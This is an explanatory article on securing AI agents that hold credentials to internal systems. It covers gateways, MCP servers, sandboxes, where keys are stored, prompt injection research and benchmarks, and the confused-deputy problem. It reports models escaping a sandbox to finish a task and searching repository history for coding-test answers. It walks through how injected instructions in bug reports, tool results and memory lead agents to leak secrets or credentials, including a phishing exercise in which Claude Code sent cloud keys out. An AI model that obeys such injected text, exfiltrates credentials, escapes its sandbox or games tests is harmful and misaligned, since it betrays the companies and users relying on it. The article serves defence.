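# Security of AI agents with access to internal systems: gateways, sandboxes and the protection of credentials

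## How an agent is connected to internal systems

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output and feeding back the results. Without connections to other systems, it can only produce text. Companies connect agents to code repositories, databases and cloud accounts so that the agents can fix bugs, answer customers or investigate failures. To give them access, companies supply credentials, which are the keys, passwords, tokens and roles that a system accepts as proof of authority. This creates a security problem because agents with these credentials often have to read text that outsiders wrote.

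How much access agents have is hard to measure from outside. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that twelve months earlier the company would have refused outright to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine among its developers. This is one company's account of how its own staff use its product, so it is a poor guide to what a bank or a hospital does. It is easier to measure how widely agents are connected than how much access they have. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains a common standard for connecting agents to tools, counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its developer kits, and according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) the monthly figure had quadrupled within the year. However, the count includes repeated downloads by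 automated builds and does not distinguish a connection to a weather service from one to a payroll database.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent the password to a live customer database would go against this advice.

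### The ticket agent

The ticket agent is a hypothetical example made of ordinary parts. A software company lets the public file bug reports on a web page. The agent reads each new report, looks for the faulty code in the company's private repository, and queries the production database, which holds live customer records, to check whether the fault has damaged any data. It then runs a test in a sandbox and posts a public reply under the report. The same service hosts the bug reports and the private repository, which will matter for the credentials.

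### One request, from report to reply

Suppose a customer reports that invoices have shown the wrong total since the last update. The harness handles the report first. It is the program around the model that holds the tools, the permissions and the approval logic. In Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, regardless of who wrote it. Here the context consists of the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the customer's report, all in one sequence. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool output typically enters the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust it, and a model can mistake a stranger's sentence for an instruction.

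The harness sends the context to an AI gateway, a service between agents and model providers or tools that holds keys, routes requests, sets limits and keeps logs. In Anthropic's description of this exchange for Claude Code, the developer's program authenticates with a credential that the gateway issued. The gateway then applies the company's access and budget rules and forwards the request with the company's own provider credential. The ticket agent's gateway handles only model requests. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies can run on their own machines, can also give access to tools and other agents with the same keys.

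The model runs on the provider's servers and produces either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments (for example, to read a file or run a query). According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. Other code carries out the request and returns the result to the conversation. For most tools, this code is part of the harness, which belongs to the company that built the agent. A few tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, and a single model request may set off several searches before the harness receives anything back. A company that inspects tool results in its harness can therefore inspect these results only after the model has read them.

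The first tool call in the invoice case requests the code that computes totals. The harness checks the call's permissions and passes it to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The ticket agent has one such server for the hosting service and another for the database. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) uses the term "host" for the application that contains the model. Under its design, the host opens a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation to itself and enforces the security rules. Each server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. This limits what a malicious server can learn, but it also means that the database server receives a query without its history and cannot determine whether it originated in an engineer's instruction or in a line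 in a bug report.

MCP servers can run on the company's machine or on someone else's. Anthropic regards this difference as bigger than it seems, because a company can read a local server's code and pin its version, whereas the operator of a remote server can change how the server behaves at any time after the company has approved it.

When the server returns the file, the harness adds it to the context and sends it with the original messages and the model's response. The loop repeats for the database query and the test. The customer's report therefore normally stays in the context at every later step, including those where the model can call the database. Each request also sends the private code and customer records that the agent has already read through the gateway to the provider.

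For the test, the model writes a short program and the harness runs it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code can reach. Sandboxes range from operating-system restrictions on a single command to a complete virtual machine. Often the sandbox contains only the code that the agent runs, not the agent itself. In Claude Code, sandboxing covers the tool that executes shell commands. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the agent loop at first ran inside a virtual machine. Anthropic then moved the loop and the local MCP servers out of it and left code execution inside. The ticket agent also has its harness and both MCP servers outside the sandbox.

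Finally, the model calls the tool that posts a reply, and the harness runs it. The model's next response contains no tool call, which ends the loop.

### Four credentials and where they sit

The ticket agent depends on a model key, a repository token, a database password and a cloud role.

The model key is an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer's account and accepts with each request until the key expires or someone revokes it. The gateway holds this key and issues the harness only a substitute, which the model provider would reject.

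The repository token is an OAuth token, which a service issues after a person or an administrator agrees that a program may act within stated limits, often for a limited time. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) brings its authorisation rules closer to how companies already use OAuth. Because the reports and the private code are on the same hosting service, a single token lets the ticket agent read the private repository and write on the public page. It is also a bearer token, so the service accepts it from anyone who presents it, without proof that they are the rightful holder. Most API keys work the same way, so anyone who copies such a token or key can use it to do whatever it authorises.

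A cloud role is a set of permissions in a cloud account. A program can take on the role without a permanent secret because the cloud provider issues temporary keys for it. The ticket agent's machine has a role so that tests can fetch files from the company's storage.

Where a credential is stored determines which programs can read it. The ticket agent's database password is in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. By default, a program's environment variables are inherited by any program it launches, so every command the harness starts can read the password unless the harness removes it first. Companies still use environment variables for credentials, and not only for agents. In LiteLLM's security checklist for its gateway, the administrator sets one environment variable to the address of the gateway's database, including the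 password, and another to the key that encrypts the credentials in that database.

The repository token is in a configuration file that any program running under the same user account can usually read. Cloud tools also store keys in such files, in locations that are easy to guess because they are the same on most machines.

The gateway stores the model key in its database. According to LiteLLM's *Production rollout*, that database also holds the keys the gateway issues and the registries of MCP servers and agents, so one database can contain the secrets of many agents. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys there but not the logs of requests and responses.

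On an employee's own computer, the keychain is a better place for credentials. It is an encrypted store, and a program must request each secret from it through the operating system. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives its virtual machine a restricted token for the session. The ticket agent has no keychain to use because it runs on a cloud server.

Software on a cloud machine gets the cloud role's temporary keys from the cloud's metadata service rather than from a file. The service has an internal address and answers requests from that machine. In the simplest configuration, it gives the keys to any program on the machine, not only the one the administrator intended. Code in a sandbox can also get them if the sandbox's network rules allow access to that address.

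An agent may also read credentials that nobody meant to give it, such as a password that a developer once saved in the repository or a customer pasted into a report. The password is then in the context and quite possibly in the gateway's logs. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance cites this gathering of prompts, company data and API keys in one system as a reason attackers find agents attractive.

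### Who can write to the agent, and who can read from it

The same components look different when sorted by who is at the other end.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug reports | Anyone | Anyone |
| Private repository | The company's developers and, indirectly, the authors of outside code they copied in | Developers, the agent |
| Production database | The company's software, which stores what customers type | Authorised staff, the agent |
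| Tool descriptions and tool results | The operator of the MCP server and the authors of the data it fetches | The model |
| Context on its way to the model | Everyone in the rows above | Administrators of the gateway, the model provider |
| Code in the sandbox | The model and the authors of any packages the code downloads | The harness |
| Network traffic from the sandbox | The code in the sandbox | Whoever runs the destination |
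| Posted replies | The agent | Anyone |

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an unauthorized person can put data in or get data out. For the ticket agent, the obvious entry point is the bug report. The database is a less obvious one, because the agent may query it and read text that a customer typed into the company name field. Data can leave through the public reply or through any traffic to a server that an outsider runs. An outsider needs only an account on the bug tracker to use both the report and the reply.

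Checking the software on this list is not enough, because the data it loads can contain an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting service, that passes its malware checks but still loads a README file with hostile instructions into the model's context. The six agencies say more broadly that every component of an agent system, including its memory and external data sources, widens the attack surface.

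Chu ranks the parties by how much trust they deserve: the developer first, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment (web pages, files, anything a tool returns). In Chu's judgement, most agents implicitly treat the environment as highly trustworthy. Chu also states formally that a defence which inspects only one layer of the system cannot detect an attack whose content stays entirely in another. This proposition comes close to restating its own assumptions, but it is a useful reminder in practice. For example, a filter on incoming bug reports cannot detect a malicious package that the test code downloads.

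### Three sources of harm

Many things can go wrong with the ticket agent even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic groups the risks by origin into attacks by outsiders, misuse by users, and misbehaviour by the model.

An outsider can attack through text, for example by filing a bug report that contains an injected instruction (text that the agent treats as a command even though its author has no authority over the agent). An outsider can also attack the harness or the gateway directly, like any other software.

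A user may have legitimate authority but use it badly. For example, an engineer might ask the ticket agent to tidy up duplicate customer records without checking what it will count as a duplicate. Anthropic's category covers both carelessness, such as running a destructive command that the user does not understand, and deliberate misuse. The agencies describe a hypothetical deliberate case in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

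The model can also make a mistake without either of these people being involved. The ticket agent might misread an honest report and change the wrong rows. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It expects less capable models to make more plain mistakes and more capable ones to find more unexpected ways around a restriction, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

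The distinction matters for choosing defences because a filter that looks for hostile text in bug reports does not prevent harm from the engineer's hasty request or from a mistake the model makes unprompted. If the agent's database password permits only reading, the agent cannot use it to change records in any of the three cases.

An incident can belong to two categories at once. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, which the employee pasted into Claude Code. One of the prompt's routine-looking steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The instructions came from the attacker but reached the agent through a user who was authorised to give it orders. Logs may not help an investigator tell the two categories apart. Anthropic points out that when an agent acts on a poisoned tool result, the log shows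 only a successful, authorised request.

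## Injected instructions

An injected instruction is text that an agent obeys even though its author has no authority over the agent. Security researchers usually call the attack prompt injection. Wording alone does not determine whether an instruction is injected. "Close all duplicates of this report" is an ordinary instruction when an engineer at the software company types it to the ticket agent, but an injected one when a customer writes it in a bug report and the agent obeys. If the agent reads the customer's words and carries on with its task, the attempt has failed.

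The definition is hard to apply because authority comes in degrees. A customer who reports a wrong invoice total is entitled to influence which code the ticket agent examines, but not which other files it opens or what it publishes. Good bug reports also contain commands, such as the steps to reproduce the fault, which the agent is supposed to follow in its test. An agent that ignored every command in a bug report would be useless, so a defence has to assess what is being requested and whether the writer may request it.

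### Jailbreaks and SQL injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to give an answthat its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. With an injected instruction, the user is usually the victim, and the action may be one that the agent performs routinely for legitimate reasons, such as opening a file or posting a reply. A model that never gives out weapon recipes may therefore still follow an injected instruction to post private source code in a reply to a bug report.

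Prompt injection is often confused with attempts to make a model answer harmful requests in published test results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 commercial models by Cisco, the network equipment company. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded up to 88.3% of the time. The attackers' methods included role play, and Cisco singles out hate speech and specialised advice as content to watch. The test therefore appears to measure mainly whether models refuse harmful requests, and is weak evidence about whether an agent would obey instructions in a stranger's bug report.

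Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and some build a query by pasting user input, such as a customer's name, directly into an SQL command. If a customer types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database executes it as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, then treats whatever the customer typed as a value to look up, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

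Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model only ever predicts the "next token" (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, so a company's instructions and a customer's report go through the same computation. Developers can mark some of the text as data, train the model to prioritise instructions, or try to detect attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can manipulate into using its authority for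 them.

This argument concerns whether a model can be guaranteed to tell instructions from data, not how often it fails to. People also receive both through the same eyes and ears, and most do not obey notes from strangers. Experiments have to measure how often models fail.

### Where the text gets in

Besides bug reports, outsiders can submit pull requests to a public repository, which are proposed code changes with a title, a description and comments. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) mentions a documented case in which a malicious issue on GitHub led an agent to send out data from private repositories.

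An agent that looks up an error message on the web reads whatever the page's owner put there, including text that human visitors cannot see. Files can also contain hidden text. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The text can also be in a file that seems trustworthy, such as the documentation of an outside library that a developer installed months ago.

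A company can easily overlook instructions injected through tool results because it trusts the tool. The ticket agent's database, for example, contains text typed by customers. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting the results of network-connected tools as rigorously as web pages, before the model reads them.

Tool descriptions tell the model what each tool is for and how to call it, and the harness puts them in the context before the model calls any tool. Because descriptions are meant to instruct the model, an injected instruction does not look out of place in one. The operator of one MCP server could write a tool description that influences how the agent uses someone else's tool.

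An injected instruction can outlast the session in which it arrived if the agent saves it to memory. Many agents keep notes, project instructions or working files between sessions, and the harness reloads them when the agent next starts. If the ticket agent saves a line from a hostile bug report on Monday, that line can affect a reply on Friday, when the report is no longer in the context. An investigator who reads only Friday's log may never find where the line came from.

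Passing messages between agents can reduce the risk from injected instructions or increase it. A company could have one agent read bug reports and pass a few structured facts to a second agent that holds the credentials, so that the second agent never sees the raw text. But if the second agent trusts the summary more than it would have trusted the report, because another agent sent it, it is more likely to follow an outsider's instruction that the summary repeats. Help Net Security gives the example of a compromised research agent that inserts instructions into its output, which a financial agent then follows by making unintended trades.

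Some attacks on agents need no injected text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that a click was genuine, so another browser extension could start them by faking a click. The instructions were Anthropic's own, and the error was in the software around the model, so training the model to distrust web pages would not have corrected it.

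### When the user pastes the attacker's text

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted a researcher's malicious prompt into Claude Code, which makes the attack hard to classify under the definition. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs (96%) of that prompt. Because the rate comes from a single prompt, it doesn't show how often such phishing works. The exercise also gives no rate for how often employees would paste such a prompt.

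Judged by who wrote it, the harmful step is an injected instruction, because its writer was playing an outsider with no authority over the employee's agent. But the employee did have authority and chose to submit the text, so Claude can also be seen as carrying out a valid order from someone who had been deceived. Anthropic calls the case a direct prompt injection, meaning that the text came through the user; in an indirect injection, the agent fetches the text itself. The label is defensible, since the employee meant to approve a routine task and presumably never noticed the harmful step, but it stretches the term. In the bug-report case, the model mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction it should follow, whereas here the instruction did come from the user, who had made the mistake of submitting it.

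Anthropic thinks the model could not have noticed anything wrong, because its model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference point, and here the user had supplied the request. It also says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. This seems a little generous to the model. Although the text came from an ordinary source, few routine tasks require sending cloud keys to an address outside the company, and a careful contractor might have stopped to ask. It is possible that a model sometimes would too, since in one run only, Claude did not complete the theft, but Anthropic does not explain that run.

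Developers have legitimate reasons to move credentials, such as setting up a new server, and a model often cannot tell from a prompt whether an address belongs to the company. Asking for confirmation every time would have caught this prompt but would also have interrupted much legitimate work. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and on the files the agent can open would have worked, because they apply regardless of who wrote the prompt.

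The exercise also accidentally created an entry point for injected instructions. When staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, someone pointed out that some internal agents read it. They added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### How often injection succeeds

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. The figures come from the security firm Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for another Claude model, Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute and used 19 scenarios.

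If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 100, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic measured a little over half that rate.

The same calculation can be done for other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an earlier model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a newer benchmark for that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

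| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (newer benchmark) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (newer benchmark) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

Rounding alone could explain the difference for Opus 4.7, because "about 0.1%" may stand for anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, which would give between 5% and 14% after 100 attempts. It cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5, where the attempts cannot have been independent with equal chances of success. The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios, while almost all of them fail in others.

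Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen show how strong this concentration can be. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. When the model used extended thinking (writing out its reasoning before it acts) without additional safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All of these successes were in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked, so the average does not describe the risk in any of the scenarios. A company with an agent like the ticket agent cannot learn from the benchmark which kind of scenario its own set-up resembles.

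Learning from failed attempts raises an attacker's combined success rate, while concentration of successes in a few scenarios lowers it. A single total cannot separate the two effects, so a measured rate below the one expected from independent attempts does not show that adapting is useless to an attacker.

Opus 5's 0.2% and Opus 4.7's 0.1% come from different tests, so the higher figure does not show a decline. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the newer benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had nearly saturated it. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the UK and US government AI institutes. Anthropic therefore helped build the test on which its own model came first, although the attacks came from a red-teaming competition, which gives some protection against selecting attacks that favor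 its model. Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

Anthropic warns against testing with a fixed set of known attacks, because a model can resist those and still be vulnerable to new ones. Other researchers have shown that defences that looked strong against a fixed list can fail when attackers adapt to them. Anthropic tested coding agents, the closest match to the ticket agent, with an automated attacker from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the figures dropped to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained this attacker against earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

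In another respect, the test may overstate the danger. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This holds for a company that watches its bug tracker, but less well where the attacker can buy access to the same model and harness and practise in private.

Indirect injection succeeded at similar rates in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly to Sol in chat. The order is reversed on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, where Sol is the most robust of the three and Luna the least, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, so these rankings are a poor basis for choosing a model.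 *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 97.13% robustness for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

Claims from outside the laboratories are less reassuring but also less precise. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

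### The same request in different words

A low attack success rate may mean that a model has learned to recognise attacks in general, or only those in the test. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tried to distinguish between the two. They gave an agent a made-up secret, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address, and a web page to summarise. The agent's tool for sending data only recorded what it would have sent. They counted a trial as a leak if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean but revealed it when the page contained the attack.

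Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The experiment dates from August 2026, but all six models come from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials covering ten kinds of openly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the demand to make sending the secret look like a technical requirement of the task, or to make the destination look like the trusted one. With these changes, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials, including every trial of the two most effective versions. Leak rates rose similarly for four of the other models. Mistral's rate, which was 26% in the openly worded trials, hardly changed.

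GPT-4o's confidentiality rule had almost no effect on these attacks. When Rahman and Kim deleted it, the openly worded attacks still never worked, and the leak rate for the rewritten ones rose only from 32% to 38%, which is within the variation between their runs. They suggest that the model ignored text that looked unrelated to its task and followed text that looked like part of it. A far broader rule, which forbade passing on the secret in any form, did reduce the leaks to zero, but when they removed the phrase "in any form" and kept the specific prohibitions, the rate rose to 49%.

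These numbers are a poor guide to current products because the agent took only a single step, the secret was in its context, and success varied enormously with the exact phrasing. Of five paraphrases of one effective attack, some never worked and some always did. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have succeeded about 96% of the time, but thirteen attacks that the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. The researchers also tried several of the attacks on ChatGPT, which has protections beyond the bare model. It leaked in none of 48 trials, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The findings are still relevant to testing, because GPT-4o would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made only of openly worded attacks.

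### Agreeing to an attack and carrying it out

Tests also differ in what they count as a success. A model may write that it will forward a file and then not do it, or it may send the file and then write a harmless reply. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures these outcomes separately on 600 invented cases covering direct and indirect injection, hostile tool results, attacks on memory, and ambiguous requests. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

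In the first measurement, another language model judged whether each response went along with the attack. With no protective wording in the prompt, failure rates ranged from 9.0% for Opus 4.7 to 44.2% for Kimi K2.5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 4.7 failed about 0.1% of the time. The two results are compatible because SafeClawBench counts agreement in words as a failure and includes attempts to extract a model's policies or stored memory. Attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each benchmark defines success.

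Tian and colleagues then checked the failed responses for evidence of harm, such as a disclosed secret or a polluted memory. Of 840 failures across the five models, 504 contained such evidence and the other 336 were only text without it. Counting only failures with evidence of harm narrows the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 considerably, from 143 against 54 to 40 against 32.

Finally, they ran matching versions of the cases in a sandbox with working tools and recorded what actually changed. In 12,000 matched pairs, some of which used prompts with protective wording, they found 347 cases of harm in the sandbox. In 291 of these, the model had passed the text check on the same case. The researchers warn against concluding that the text judge missed 291 attacks, because the two results came from separate runs with different prompts and tools. Harm occurred in the sandbox in about 3% of cases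 both when the model had failed the text check (56 of 1,834) and when it had passed (291 of 10,166). Across all the models and prompts together, the text result was therefore almost no guide to whether the same case would end in harm when the model had working tools.

Protective wording in the prompt also had a smaller effect on the agents' actions than on their replies. A layered set of warnings reduced agreement with attacks by about two thirds, from 28% to 9%, but reduced harm in the sandbox by about two fifths, from 124 to 76 cases in 3,000. A company that tests the ticket agent by reading its replies could therefore overestimate how well its warnings work.

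### Whether training can solve the problem

The case for training rests on how quickly attack success rates have fallen. In the coding test, attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and 0.56% of the time against Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and finds this more exciting than its other scores. The Decoder makes a stronger claim in its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, based on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

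That zero depends on additional safeguards, which scan incoming text and block dangerous actions. Without them, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded. Progress has also been uneven across models and tasks. Only 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in the coding test, but 29.7% succeeded in the browser test without safeguards. In the same browser test, fewer than 1% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded.

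Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. They used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained the model separately on each collection. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model retrained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, which succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other. These numbers are small, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to the tools' tendency to keep rewording a trick that works, so that the larger collection mostly contained more versions of the same tricks.

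The researchers then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before, which suggests that it wasn't resisting attacks simply by refusing more requests. But attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

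Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. The evidence fits both claims, since training has reduced the rate of successful attacks by large factors, but every model tested without other safeguards still fails sometimes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a low enough rate counts as a solution. A low rate would be enough for accidents, which are not aimed at weak spots, but an attacker can try again, and with the ticket agent another attempt takes only one more bug report. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand reports would be 63%. The true figure could be far lower if the agent has no weak spot or far higher if it has one, and somebody might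 notice a thousand strange reports. David C advises companies to look for failed tool calls because attackers usually need to refine their text. He also suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

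## Acting with someone else's authority

An injected instruction is useful to an attacker only if the agent can do something the attacker cannot. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Programs had this weakness long before language models. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

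### The compiler and the billing file

The company was Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

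The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The access check passed because it tested the compiler's permissions, which were sufficient. The request did not show that a user without permission had chosen the file.

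Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write outside the user's directory, it would break useful requests. If it refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to that directory. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a new sensitive file. He also points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone granted the licence.

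Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the licence. The compiler could not tell the operating system which one it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose one before opening a file, which would have saved the billing records. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files.

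### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler had ambient authority, which means it only had to name a file and an operation, and the operating system decided whether to allow the operation based on the compiler's identity and licence. Most computers still work this way. A program that an employee starts can normally open any file the employee can, whatever the program is for.

Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it.

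Hardy had an interest in this conclusion because he was by then a senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities. Miller, Yee and Shapiro support it in *Capability Myths Demolished*. They compare several models of access control and conclude that pure capability systems are much better at avoiding confused deputies than access control lists, which record who may use each resource.

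The ticket agent's repository token falls between a capability and ambient authority. Like a capability, it works for anyone who holds it, but it doesn't identify a particular file. The agent can name any file in any repository the token covers, so its authority within those repositories is ambient.

### Impersonation and privilege escalation

In impersonation, an attacker makes a system accept a request as someone else's, for example by sending it from another computer with a stolen token. At Tymshare, by contrast, the operating system correctly identified the compiler as the program making the request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems in which agents pass work to each other, therefore lists stolen tokens separately from confused deputies. Stronger proof of identity makes a stolen token harder to use, but it would not have protected the billing records at Tymshare.

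Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those one was given, and here researchers draw the line in different places. *Delegation Without Trust* uses the term when injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task does not require, such as a broader scope. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats the confused deputy as a means of escalation. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, its definition requires that

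(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

and that the agent accesses the target at the user's request. In its example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up. The agent's permissions stay the same while the employee's reach grows, so whether this counts as escalation depends on whose permissions one looks at.

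The formal definition fits injected instructions poorly because it assumes that an authenticated user gives the command and lacks the right to what it requests. If an engineer with full access asks an agent to summarise a web page and text on the page takes control of the agent, the definition doesn't apply, because the engineer has the necessary rights. *Delegation Without Trust* would still call the agent a confused deputy. That broader usage suits the ticket agent better, since the company never gave its customers authority to command the agent.

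### The same mistake in the ticket agent

| At Tymshare | In the ticket agent's case |
|---|---|
| A user of the compiler | A customer who files a bug report |
| The compiler | The agent |
| The name of the billing file | A sentence asking for a private file |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The repository token |
| The operating system | The code-hosting service |
| Overwritten billing records | A published private file |

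Suppose a customer reports a fault, claims that it lies in a private file, and asks the agent to quote the file in its reply. The model calls a tool to read the file. The harness confirms that the agent is allowed to use this tool and passes the call to the MCP server, which sends the request with the repository token. The hosting service accepts the token and returns the file. The model then calls the reply tool, which the agent is also allowed to use, and posts the file publicly. Every check concerned the agent's permissions, and no component checked whether the customer was allowed to read the file.

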